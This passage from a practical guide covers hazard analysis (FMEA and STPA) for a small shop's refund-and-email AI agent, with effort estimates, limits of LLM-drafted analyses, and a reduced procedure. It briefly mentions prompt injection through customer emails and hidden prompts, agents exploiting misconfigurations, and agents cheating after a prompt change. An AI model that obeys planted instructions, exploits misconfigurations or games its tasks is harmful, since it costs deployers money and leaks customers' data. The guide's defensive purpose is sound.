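A team can also do STPA in short weekly meetings. *STPA for program management* (Ram and Holthaus, 2025) describes an analysis of a Google programme that selects training material on generative AI. Three people met for about an hour a week over four months, or about 50 person-hours in total. Ram and Holthaus call the result accurate but not exhaustive.

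All these figures come from people who promote STPA and chose which projects to present. Another ordinary design review might also have found some of the seven flaws. Thomas and colleagues count as successes several cases in which STPA identified a flaw weeks before it caused a major outage. The outages still happened, so a budget for analysis needs to include time for repairs.

### An estimate for the shop

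With four types of unsafe control action and four classes of loss scenario, even a small system with 5 components and 20 commands can produce hundreds of entries, as Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues show in *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025):

$$20 \times 4 = 80 \text{ unsafe control actions}, \qquad 80 \times 4 = 320 \text{ loss scenarios}$$

At five minutes each, the scenarios alone would take almost 27 hours.

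The shop has about eight commands: the agent issues refunds and sends email, and the owner writes the prompt, supplies the returns policy, chooses the tools, sets the refund limit, switches the agent off and reverses refunds. These commands give 32 possible unsafe control actions and up to 128 scenarios. The estimate below assumes that the owner writes scenarios only for the 12 most serious unsafe control actions, and that the FMEA covers four failure modes for each of the five steps in a refund conversation.

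| Task | Assumption | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| FMEA: requirements | 5 steps, 12 minutes each | 1 |
| FMEA: failure modes, effects and causes | 20 rows, 6 minutes each | 2 |
| FMEA: ratings | 20 rows, 3 minutes each | 1 |
| FMEA: actions | 10 rows, 6 minutes each | 1 |
| STPA: losses and hazards | One sitting | 1 |
| STPA: control structure | 8 commands and their feedback, 15 minutes each | 2 |
| STPA: unsafe control actions | 32 combinations, 3 minutes each | 1.6 |
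| STPA: loss scenarios | 48 scenarios, 5 minutes each | 4 |
| STPA: safety constraints | 12 constraints, 10 minutes each | 2 |

The FMEA comes to 5 hours and the STPA to about 11, or two working days for both. The estimates in minutes are guesses that aren't based on published measurements, and a first attempt could easily take twice as long. Writing all 128 scenarios would add nearly 7 hours.

On these assumptions, STPA takes twice as much effort as FMEA, whereas Leveson and Thomas write that STPA took much less effort than the traditional methods. The size of the system may explain the difference. An FMEA of an aircraft needs rows for thousands of parts, but the shop's FMEA covers only five steps.

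If the owner's time is worth $50 an hour, both analyses together cost about $800. By the earlier estimate, wrong-order refunds cost the shop $120 a month, so even preventing all of them would take nearly seven months to recover that $800, not counting the cost of coding the fixes. Frequent small losses are therefore a rather weak reason to do the full analysis. Rare losses that could close the business, such as a leak of customers' addresses, are a better reason, although the owner cannot calculate a payback period for them.

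### Learning the methods

The estimate also assumes that the owner already knows both methods. Holthaus's *Teaching a new way to prevent outages at Google* reports that STPA takes longer to learn than its four steps suggest. A two-day workshop on control structures gave seven of the company's engineers a solid start, but they needed more practice and expert guidance to become skilled. The hardest part to teach was how much detail to put in the diagram. Google then offered a three-day workshop on the whole method. About half of those who registered attended, and most attendees did not go on to try STPA on their own systems.

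These were software engineers whose employer paid for their time, and they had experts to help them. Mylius expects that someone who already works in system safety could learn enough STPA in a few weeks. A shop owner starts with less knowledge and has nobody to ask.

The owner of a small deployment has a much simpler system to analyse. Holthaus reports that a typical control structure at Google has 10 to 15 boxes, and that one with only four immediately showed that a controller lacked the information it needed for its decisions. Analyses often found missing feedback, because developers design command paths carefully and spend less time on the feedback.

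Falzone and Treynor Sloss describe a 2021 outage in which a program that reclaims unused computing capacity received figures that were too low and scheduled a cut to a critical service. The system delayed the cut for several weeks so that somebody could object, but it never notified anyone that the cut was pending. An owner with only an hour for STPA could spend it asking, for each command, how anyone would find out that the command was wrong.

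### Drafts from a language model

Writing entries takes up most of the estimated hours, and a language model can do it in minutes. Hong and colleagues used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to help with an STPA of the hiking-trail assistant. They identified 20 groups of people whom the assistant might affect, 145 losses and 1,159 hazards. Analysing all the losses for hazards took a few minutes and cost less than $2. The researchers say they would not otherwise have anticipated some of the hazards, such as recommending trails in ecologically sensitive areas.

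When a model drafts this many hazards, people spend their time reading them instead of writing them. Checking 1,159 hazards at one minute each would take more than 19 hours. Hong and colleagues had the model merge similar hazards, with a person deciding how finely to divide them, and ended with 50. Merging saves time, but reviewers can miss a rare, specific hazard once it has been merged into a general one.

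The model also proposed 10 to 15 safeguards for each hazard. The researchers liked one that would connect users' social media or fitness accounts to improve the recommendations, but this would also give the assistant more personal data to leak. Going through the four types of unsafe control action then exposed a weakness in a monitoring dashboard the researchers had designed. Nothing ensured that an operator would look at it regularly, or keep reading it after too many alerts.

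Hong and colleagues present this as an illustration. It shows that a model can produce a long, partly useful list, but it does not measure how many of the entries a safety engineer would accept.

In *Safety Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models*, Qi, Zhao and colleagues (2023) compared ChatGPT's analyses with human experts' earlier analyses of two systems, a car's automatic emergency brake and a scheme for managing electricity demand. They tried a single request, repeated requests, and an exchange in which the experts and ChatGPT repeatedly responded to each other. ChatGPT was inadequate without human intervention, but more interaction could produce better results than the experts had achieved alone. Prompts written specifically for STPA made the entries more relevant but the analysis less comprehensive. The models behind ChatGPT have improved greatly since then, so the study is now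 mainly of historical interest.

Raeisdanaei and colleagues cite two other early studies in which at most about half of the drafted entries were correct. In their own test, they gave GPT-4o a diagram of an aircraft's wheel brakes, a list of losses and hazards, and some examples, then asked it for 50 unsafe control actions and 50 loss scenarios. Annotators familiar with STPA labelled 39 of the unsafe control actions (78%) and 49 of the scenarios (98%) as correct and useful.

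The 98% figure is too high. The list of hazards included some from unrelated systems, and 22 of the 50 scenarios concerned those hazards. One scenario in the analysis of wheel brakes reads "Satellite communication error prevents scientific data collection". The annotators accepted all 22, although the researchers define an entry as incorrect if it does not pertain to the system. Excluding them leaves 27 useful scenarios out of 50, or 54%. The annotators knew STPA and still approved irrelevant scenarios, so a tired shop owner may well approve a plausible row about a tool the agent does not have.

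GPT-4o did better at checking links between entries. Given 75 pairs of hazards and losses from five examples in the STPA handbook, it found every link in the handbook and suggested others, several of which the researchers judged belonged there. For instance, the handbook had not connected needless radiation exposure of a non-patient with physical injury to a non-patient. An owner can verify a suggestion like that quickly.

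*AI Powered Failure Mode and Effect Analysis in Safety Critical Industry* (Diwakaruni and Krishnamurthy, 2026) tested language models on filling in FMEA worksheets from diagrams of car systems. Measured against answers validated by an expert with over 12 years' experience, the models were 92% accurate at extracting signals and classifying components, and 70–90% accurate at rating severity, occurrence and detectability. The 92% figure is for reading the diagram, which is easier than thinking of how the parts could fail. The models could not reliably invent new ways to detect a failure, which is where a shop with silent failures most needs ideas.

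In *From Safety Documentation to Safety Knowledge Support*, Gangopadhyay, Adler and colleagues (2026) reviewed 90 papers on language models in safety engineering, including 29 on FMEA and 10 on STPA. Of the 90, 26 discussed ideas without a full implementation, and 38 relied mainly on prompts. The reviewers found that models quickly produce useful candidates, but with recurring faults, including missed rare hazards, generic or duplicate entries, and weak safeguards. They warn that published examples may be in the models' training data. That data may include several analyses of aircraft brakes, but it contains no analysis of this shop's agent.

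### Errors that are hard to notice

A person can find irrelevant entries by reading the draft, but omissions are harder to find. A draft can have high precision (the share of its entries that are useful) even when it has low recall (the share of real hazards that it contains).

Suppose a model drafts 50 different hazards and the owner rightly accepts 40, giving a precision of 80%. Recall is 67% if the agent has 60 real hazards, but only 20% if it has 200. The owner reads the same 50 entries in both cases and cannot tell which is true. The 78% and 98% that Raeisdanaei and colleagues report are measures of precision, so they do not measure how much the drafts left out. A long, tidy list may also discourage the owner from looking for more hazards.

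Ratings from a model look more reliable than they are. An RPN is right only if all three ratings are right, apart from lucky cancellations. If each rating is correct 80% of the time and the errors are independent, all three are correct in about half of the rows:

$$0.8^3 \approx 0.51$$

At 70% accuracy the figure is 34%, and at 90% it is 73%. A second run may also give different ratings, for the same reasons an agent's behaviour varies. Human teams disagree too, but a colleague who rates a failure 3 can usually point to something they have seen, whereas a model without access to the shop's records can only guess how often customers have two recent orders. Gangopadhyay and colleagues recommend treating such scores as candidates for expert review, with the evidence and assumptions recorded beside them. The shop would therefore link each entry to a line in the prompt, a tool's permissions or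 a count from the order records, and mark entries without such support.

Another risk arises when the same model drafts the analysis and runs the agent. If the model tends to treat a timeout as a failure, it may retry the refund as an agent and also fail to list the retry as a hazard. This concern rests more on reasoning than on measurement. Acting and analysing are also different tasks, so a model may identify a hazard when asked what could go wrong and still miss it while handling a customer's request. Using another vendor's model for the draft is an easy precaution, though models trained on similar text may share the same gaps.

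### STPA applied to the drafting tool

A tool that drafts hazard analyses can itself cause harm if people rely on a faulty draft. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, July 2026) applies STPA to this kind of tool. The control structure includes the language model, a set of automatic checks, a component that compares drafts from different models, a gate that can block the final report, and an engineer. The hazards identified include an unlogged call to the model, a report with two parts from different model versions, a report emailed with unresolved errors, and tampering with the system description to steer the analysis. The shop could face the last of these if the owner pastes in customers' emails, which may contain instructions to the model.

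The researchers used these hazards and the resulting constraints to derive 21 rules for what the tool writes and 8 for how it operates. In their design, ordinary code creates an empty slot for every combination of controller, command and type of unsafe control action, and the model must either fill the slot or explain why the combination does not apply. The model therefore cannot skip a combination, but it can still fill a slot badly or miss an important context. An owner can easily copy this design by creating the same 32 slots in a spreadsheet.

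The researchers then had the tool analyse its own design, to see whether the rules would emerge again. A pair of stronger models, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4, recovered 18 of the 21 writing rules and all 8 operating rules. A weaker pair recovered 12 writing rules and 3 operating rules. The choice of model clearly affects the draft. However, the program that counted recovered rules searched the text for set patterns of words, so a match does not mean that an expert would find the entry useful.

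In another test, the researchers gave the tool 20 adversarial prompts that they had not used in writing the rules. Adding the 21 writing rules to the tool's instructions raised its average safety score from 1.03 to 1.85, but adding a general instruction to be helpful, harmless and honest did not raise it. This suggests that an owner should ask the drafting model for specific things, such as a way to test each constraint, because telling it to "be careful" may achieve very little.

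In earlier exploratory runs, coverage of the expected hazards had seemed to jump to 100%, but the jump disappeared when the researchers repeated the test with settings that removed random variation. They report this as a warning against judging language models from unrepeated runs.

Comparing drafts from two models was also difficult. The tool's first version matched entries by their identifiers, so it reported total disagreement when two models used different names for the same controller. Matching by shared words helped, but comparing meanings found 43 to 61 percentage points more matches among the losses, hazards, unsafe control actions and constraints. Missed matches inflate any estimate that uses the overlap between two lists to work out what both have missed. In the earlier example, the owner's and colleague's lists shared four entries, which gave an estimate of 30 failure modes. If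 different wording had hidden two of those matches, the estimate would have doubled to 60.

### What the owner has to decide

Qi and colleagues sort risks by whether the analyst knows about them and whether they appear in the general knowledge that a model learns from. A model helps most with risks that are widely known but that this particular analyst has overlooked. The double refund is a good example. A model is much less likely to know that the shop changes its returns policy on the website first and tells the agent days later. The work could divide like this:

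| Part of the analysis | What a model can add | What the owner has to supply |
|---|---|---|
| Losses | People and harms the owner has forgotten | Which losses matter, and how much of each is tolerable |
| Control structure | A first table, with possible gaps in feedback | The real permissions, credentials and working habits |
| Failure modes and unsafe control actions | Entries for every step and command | Local facts, and the removal of irrelevant entries |
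| Loss scenarios | Several possible causes for each entry | Checks on whether each cause can occur in this system |
| Ratings | A suggested score with its assumptions | Counts from records, test results and the final score |
| Safeguards | Several options | The choice, the money and any change in permissions |

The owner should write a short list of losses and failure modes before reading the model's draft, so that the draft adds to the owner's thinking without replacing it. Jeffrey Snover, an engineer at Google, told The Prodcast that when analysts asked what a system was supposed to do, they often got silence, which is useful because it shows that nobody has decided. A language model will usually answer the same question fluently, and the owner may accept its answer without noticing that the shop never decided.

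Which risks are tolerable depends on the shop's finances and its customers. Asking customers with two recent orders to confirm an order number would slow some conversations, but might save most of the money the shop loses to wrong-order refunds. A model can set out that choice and estimate its effects, but the owner has to decide whether the saving is worth the annoyance, and whether the agent should be able to issue refunds at all.

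## A reduced procedure and its upkeep

Many owners will not spend two working days on hazard analysis. A shorter procedure can keep the questions that lead to controls and drop most of the scoring and listing. For the shop it might take eight and a half hours:

| Step | What the owner does | Minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Losses | Lists the outcomes the shop and its customers would not accept | 30 |
| Commands | Lists everything the agent's credentials permit and removes what the agent does not need | 90 |
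| Irreversible commands | Marks the commands whose effects nobody could undo in time | 30 |
| STPA questions | Asks the four STPA questions about unsafe control actions for each marked command | 80 |
| Limits | Turns the answers into limits outside the model | 60 |
| Short FMEA | Lists the failures that no limit stops | 40 |
| Planted faults | Tests the detectors | 180 |

The times in minutes are guesses and exclude programming, which may take longer than everything else. As with the FMEA, a second person should work separately at first.

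The list of commands comes from the settings page of each service, because tool descriptions show only what the owner intended. PocketOS lost its database through a token that could do far more than its owner knew. Suppose the shop's owner finds this:

| Credential | What the agent needs | What else it permits |
|---|---|---|
| Order system | Look up an order | Edit or delete orders, export all customers' details |
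| Payment service | Refund an order | Charge saved cards, change the bank account that receives the shop's money |
| Email account | Reply to a customer | Write to anyone, read and delete old mail, forward mail elsewhere |

The shop's agent can act only through its tools, so today it cannot charge a card. A faulty or carelessly added tool could change that. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026) advises organisations to expect agents to find and exploit misconfigurations frequently. Replacing each credential with a narrower one removes most of the entries in the right-hand column without any analysis. If a service offers no narrower credential, the extra commands stay on the list.

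A command counts as irreversible unless somebody would notice a mistake and undo its effects in time. Emails clearly count. Refunds also count because the owner may not notice an error within 24 hours. Looking up an order changes nothing, and email is the only way the agent can leak what it reads, so the questions about email cover that risk. Two marked commands and four questions make eight combinations, compared with 32 in the full analysis.

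IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's media and technology regulator, describes a similar way of sorting an agent's work. The software firm Dayos, preparing an agent to handle internal IT requests, scored each type of request on the severity of a mistake, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. It did not score frequency. The agent handles 60% of requests without an engineer, needs an engineer's approval for 30%, and does not handle the remaining 10%.

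Reversibility is easy to misjudge. Dayos classes password resets and access requests as fully reversible, but someone wrongly given access may read confidential files before the company withdraws it. The owner should therefore ask whether anyone can undo a command's effects as well as the command itself.

### The shop's page

The finished page starts with the date, the model and prompt versions, and the names of two people who can switch the agent off. Below these come the losses: money paid that the shop does not owe, a customer left without money or misled, and personal details sent to the wrong person. The main table covers the two marked commands:

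| Command | Unsafe when | Limit or check outside the model |
|---|---|---|
| Refund | Withheld although the shop owes it | Nightly list of returned parcels without a refund |
| Refund | Given for the wrong order, twice, or against the policy | Customer confirms the order number if there are two recent orders; one refund per order; code checks the return date |
| Refund | Given before the goods are back | Code waits until staff mark the parcel as received |
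| Refund | Stopped partway through a return, or continued past the amount owed | Any second refund on an order goes to the owner |
| Email | Withheld although a customer has written | Hourly test message; daily list of unanswered customers |
| Email | Given with another customer's details in it | Order lookup returns only this customer's orders; email goes only to the address on the order |
| Email | Given before the payment service accepts the refund | Payment program sends all confirmations |
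| Email | Continued endlessly because the customer's automatic reply keeps answering | Ten emails per conversation |

The email loop is new, and came from asking what it would mean for email to go on too long. A short FMEA then covers what the limits do not stop, sorted by severity. The test results are invented:

| Remaining failure | Severity | What would reveal it | Latest test |
|---|---|---|---|
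| Agent states a returns rule the shop does not have | 7 | Second model compares each reply with the policy; owner reads ten random transcripts a day | Second model flagged 13 of 20 planted replies and 1 of 20 clean twins |
| Customer confirms the wrong order without reading | 5 | Payment service's notice to the customer names the item | Not tested |
| Payment service pays twice on one request | 5 | Nightly comparison with the payment ledger | Not tested |
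| Agent writes in its own words that a failed refund went through | 4 | Nightly comparison with the payment ledger | Flagged 20 of 20 planted emails and 0 of 20 clean twins |

The invented policy is the shop's most serious remaining problem. It has the highest severity, no firm limit, and a detector that misses about a third of cases. The owner could have the agent send a link to the policy instead of explaining it.

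### What the cuts cost

A list this short can do without the RPN, because severity sorts the rows well enough. Without the RPN, the shop loses a way to compare a frequent small loss with a rare large one, but where it has counts of how often failures occur, it can compare estimated losses in dollars instead. The procedure omits occurrence scores until there are trials, so rows of equal severity stay in no particular order.

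Without full lists of loss scenarios, the owner may overlook faults in the limits themselves. The entry "one refund per order", for example, doesn't specify when the payment code must record the order. The owner can catch some of these faults by trying to break each limit. In its advice on OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, IMDA recommends attempting forbidden actions to confirm that the restrictions work. The shop could use the payment service's test mode to request a refund, cut the connection before the reply arrives, and request the refund again.

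Ignoring reversible commands is the riskiest way to shorten the procedure. The oversized Azure database was easy to delete, but its cost kept growing because nobody checked it. The owner should therefore also mark any command that keeps costing money until somebody stops it.

The page also has no control structure, so it does not show problems between people, such as the owner updating the agent's returns policy late. A list of changes that require another review can cover the most likely of these problems.

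With those additions, the procedure would probably have led to a useful control in all six documented cases. This is weak evidence, because those cases shaped the procedure.

### When to look again

Different changes affect different parts of the page:

| Change | Analysis to repeat | Tests to rerun |
|---|---|---|
| New model version | None | All test conversations and planted faults |
| Edited prompt, or new examples in the context | None | All test conversations |
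| New returns policy | None, but the agent's copy changes the same day | Questions about returns |
| New tool or wider permission | Whole procedure for that command | Its limits and detectors |
| Change at the payment or email service | What the credentials permit | Limits and planted faults |
| Much higher volume | Whether people can still notice and undo mistakes in time | None |
| Three months without any of these | What the credentials permit | Everything |

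The losses and permitted commands do not depend on the model, so a new version needs tests but no new analysis. Those tests should include the planted faults, because a new model may word its emails differently and the program that looks for refund confirmations may no longer recognise them. Since the vendor can change the model without notice, a program should also run the test conversations every week. Sixty varied conversations would reveal a large change in behaviour but not a small one.

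The number of conversations matters because the owner's time does not grow with it. If the shop goes from 200 conversations a day to 600, ten transcripts cover 1.7% of them instead of 5%, and about three times as many second refunds wait for the owner's decision.

IMDA also recommends deciding in advance which changes trigger a review, but it divides them differently, suggesting a lighter review for prompt refinements and possibly a full governance review for model updates. A full review of a new model may be sensible for the complex multi-agent systems IMDA has in mind here. A light review of prompts is harder to defend, because a single added sentence made many more of Vaid's agents cheat. A shop should test a prompt edit as thoroughly as a new model.

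### Incidents and near misses

NIST, NSA and CISA define a near miss as an event that did not become an incident but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of doing so. Their definition of an incident covers only significant actions that nobody instructed, so it excludes those an attacker caused by planting instructions. That distinction helps developers who study how models behave, but a shop loses the same money either way. The owner can use a simpler rule and record every loss and every case in which only the last check or luck prevented one.

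Each record then changes the page:

1. The owner switches off the command involved and reverses whatever is still reversible.
2. Before anyone edits the prompt, the owner saves the full context, the tool results and the model version.
3. The owner looks for the event on the page. If it is there, the owner notes which limit or detector failed. If it is missing, the owner adds a row.
4. Someone repairs the limit or detector and adds the event to the planted faults.
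5. The owner switches the command back on after the test passes.

The three agencies likewise recommend verifying and strengthening containment before an agent resumes work. IMDA adds that nobody, including the agent, should be able to delete the logs of a failure.

Near misses can also supply the occurrence rates that the procedure leaves out. Suppose that in one month the payment code asks 50 customers to confirm an order number, and ten reply that the agent has chosen the wrong order. Before any money moves, the shop has learned that the agent picks the wrong order in about 20% of such cases. The true rate is probably higher, because some customers will have said yes without reading. Any limit in code can produce such a count if it logs both the commands it checks and the ones it blocks.

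### Checklists and official guidance

Using a ready-made list takes less time than any analysis. One of the best known is the *Top 10 for Agentic Applications* from OWASP (2025), a software security organisation, which drew on more than 100 contributors. OWASP offers it as a starting point for reducing security risks. At the launch, OWASP linked the entries to real incidents. For example, the first entry, agent goal hijack, covers hidden prompts that made assistants leak data. The list also introduces a principle called least agency, which Aikido, a security company, summarises as giving an agent only the autonomy it needs for safe, bounded tasks.

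Singapore's framework is broader, with sections on permissions, human approval, testing and monitoring, and case studies from companies. Singapore's digital ministry, MDDI, presents it as guidance in *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), so it creates no new legal duty. IMDA does ask deployers to assess the likelihood and impact of each risk, and it recommends threat modelling, or working out how an attacker could compromise the system. It does not prescribe FMEA, STPA or any other method for finding accidents that happen without an attacker. It also illustrates how to divide responsibility among senior leaders, product teams, cybersecurity teams and users, though in the shop the owner would have the responsibilities of the first three.

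NIST, the US standards agency, has several projects on agents, but little of the work is ready for a shop to use. The *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) is meant to produce voluntary guidelines and industry standards. A blog series that includes *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) covers how agents identify themselves and obtain permissions. *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* is a project to select security controls for different uses of AI. The proposed uses include single agents and groups of agents, but the only detailed outline so far is for predictive AI. The ten practices from NIST, NSA and CISA are complete, but they are voluntary and mainly address organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, with a note that they may also apply to deployers.

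Federal agencies now write "super intelligence" where they used to write "artificial intelligence", under an executive order of September 2026, so an owner who searches for these documents using "AI agent" may miss the newer ones.

NIST's *Just Published* (2026) announces a cybersecurity guide for businesses with no employees, which make up 81.9% of the 34.8 million small businesses in the United States. The guide includes templates, editable worksheets and three hypothetical cases, which is the format a small deployer needs. But cybersecurity in the usual sense does not cover mistakes such as an agent refunding the wrong order.

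The Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, offers more specialised help with groups of agents. Its report, *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025), describes six ways such groups fail. One is conformity bias, in which agents reinforce each other's errors instead of checking them. The report covers how to identify and measure these failures, but leaves each organisation to assess their severity and choose remedies, because both depend on the deployment. It is of little use to a shop with only one agent.

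*AgentStripes* (Naik, Poudel and colleagues, 2026) is a maturity model, a scale of how well developers have built something. It rates 40 capabilities of a released agent, such as whether a run can continue without limit, and places the release on a level from 0 to 7 stripes. It separately records the strength of the evidence, from documentation to independent testing. No agent can exceed two stripes unless runs have demonstrated its safety behaviours.

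Naik and colleagues applied the model to 30 public agents using only code and documentation. Seventeen received one stripe and one received two. For the other 12, the language models used as judges lacked the files they needed. When the researchers changed the evidence given to the judges, only 11 of 22 levels stayed the same. Nobody has yet validated the levels, so an owner should not yet choose an agent by its stripes. A level also describes the software as released, so it doesn't cover the shop's credentials, returns policy or customers. The model's distinction between described and demonstrated safeguards is still worth copying, and the shop's page does so with its "latest test" column.

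### A checklist or an analysis

There is a strong case that a checklist is enough. Most of the controls that would have prevented the documented losses are generic. An owner could write them on a card:

- Keep credentials for live systems out of the agent's reach.
- Keep a tested backup with another company.
- Set a spending alert.
- Let only a person run destructive commands.

These four lines would probably have prevented or limited the Azure bill and the losses at SaaStr, PocketOS and DataTalks.Club. None of them requires the owner to imagine how an accident might happen, which people do unreliably, as the hospital teams showed. A list such as OWASP's also covers attacks that a shop owner is unlikely to think of.

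The card does nothing about the double refund, which needs only the permission to issue refunds. The same goes for the email loop and the refund sent before the parcel arrives. The owner finds all three by asking the STPA questions about this shop's own commands.

General advice can also be impractical without local analysis. IMDA gives payments and sent messages as examples of irreversible actions that may need human approval. If the shop's owner approved every email, they would have at least 200 to check each day, which would take more than three hours at a minute each, and IMDA warns that people stop paying attention. The owner has to work out which few emails and refunds a person should review, and cannot do that from a general list.

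A sensible order is to spend the first hour on a checklist and then apply the procedure to any irreversible commands that remain. An agent that only reads documents and drafts text for a person to send may have no such commands, and a checklist and a few planted faults are probably enough for it.

### When a day is not enough

The reduced procedure is unsuitable where a mistake could injure someone. Suppose the shop starts selling child car seats, and a customer asks whether a seat is still safe after a crash. The shop could not run enough test conversations to show that the agent's error rate is acceptably low. The agent should pass such questions to a person who knows the answer. If answering them is the agent's main job, the shop needs a safety engineer.

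*Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) sorts deployments by the likely consequences of failure. Healthcare, critical infrastructure and legal systems are in the top tier because the harm is irreversible. Recruitment and financial accounts are in the second. The tiers give a quick warning, but an owner should not rely on the field of use alone. Scheduling is in the third tier, "limited consequence", although nobody could undo the calendar agent's leak of a medical appointment.

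Teams need legal advice before they use an agent for decisions about jobs, credit, insurance or medical care. The law may require particular assessments, records or human review, and a one-page worksheet will not meet those requirements. X0PA, a recruitment company in IMDA's case studies, leaves shortlisting and final selection to people.

Several interacting agents create more combinations than a day allows. Among *n* agents, the number of pairs is

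$$\frac{n(n-1)}{2}$$

The number of pairs of agents grows faster than the number of agents. Two agents form one pair, five form ten, and the 26 agents at Stability Solutions, another of IMDA's examples, form 325. Reid and colleagues warn that agents that are safe individually may not be safe together. IMDA describes a support agent that offers refunds to settle complaints quickly while a second agent blocks large refunds to protect revenue. Because the reduced procedure examines one command at a time, both agents could pass it, and the shop would still promise customers refunds that it does not pay.

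Commands that nobody can limit or reverse are the clearest reason to stop. An agent that controls an ordinary web browser can do almost anything a person could do with it, so the owner cannot list every command. Replacing the browser with a few narrow tools makes a complete list possible. The agent can also prepare the work for a person to carry out. At Bank of Singapore, agents draft memos on where customers' wealth comes from, and staff make the decisions.

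If a command could ruin the business and, by the end of the day, still has no limit and cannot be undone, the owner should remove it. If the agent is useless without that command, the shop should not deploy the agent until an expert has found a way to contain it. The expert can start from the page's list of losses and permitted commands.
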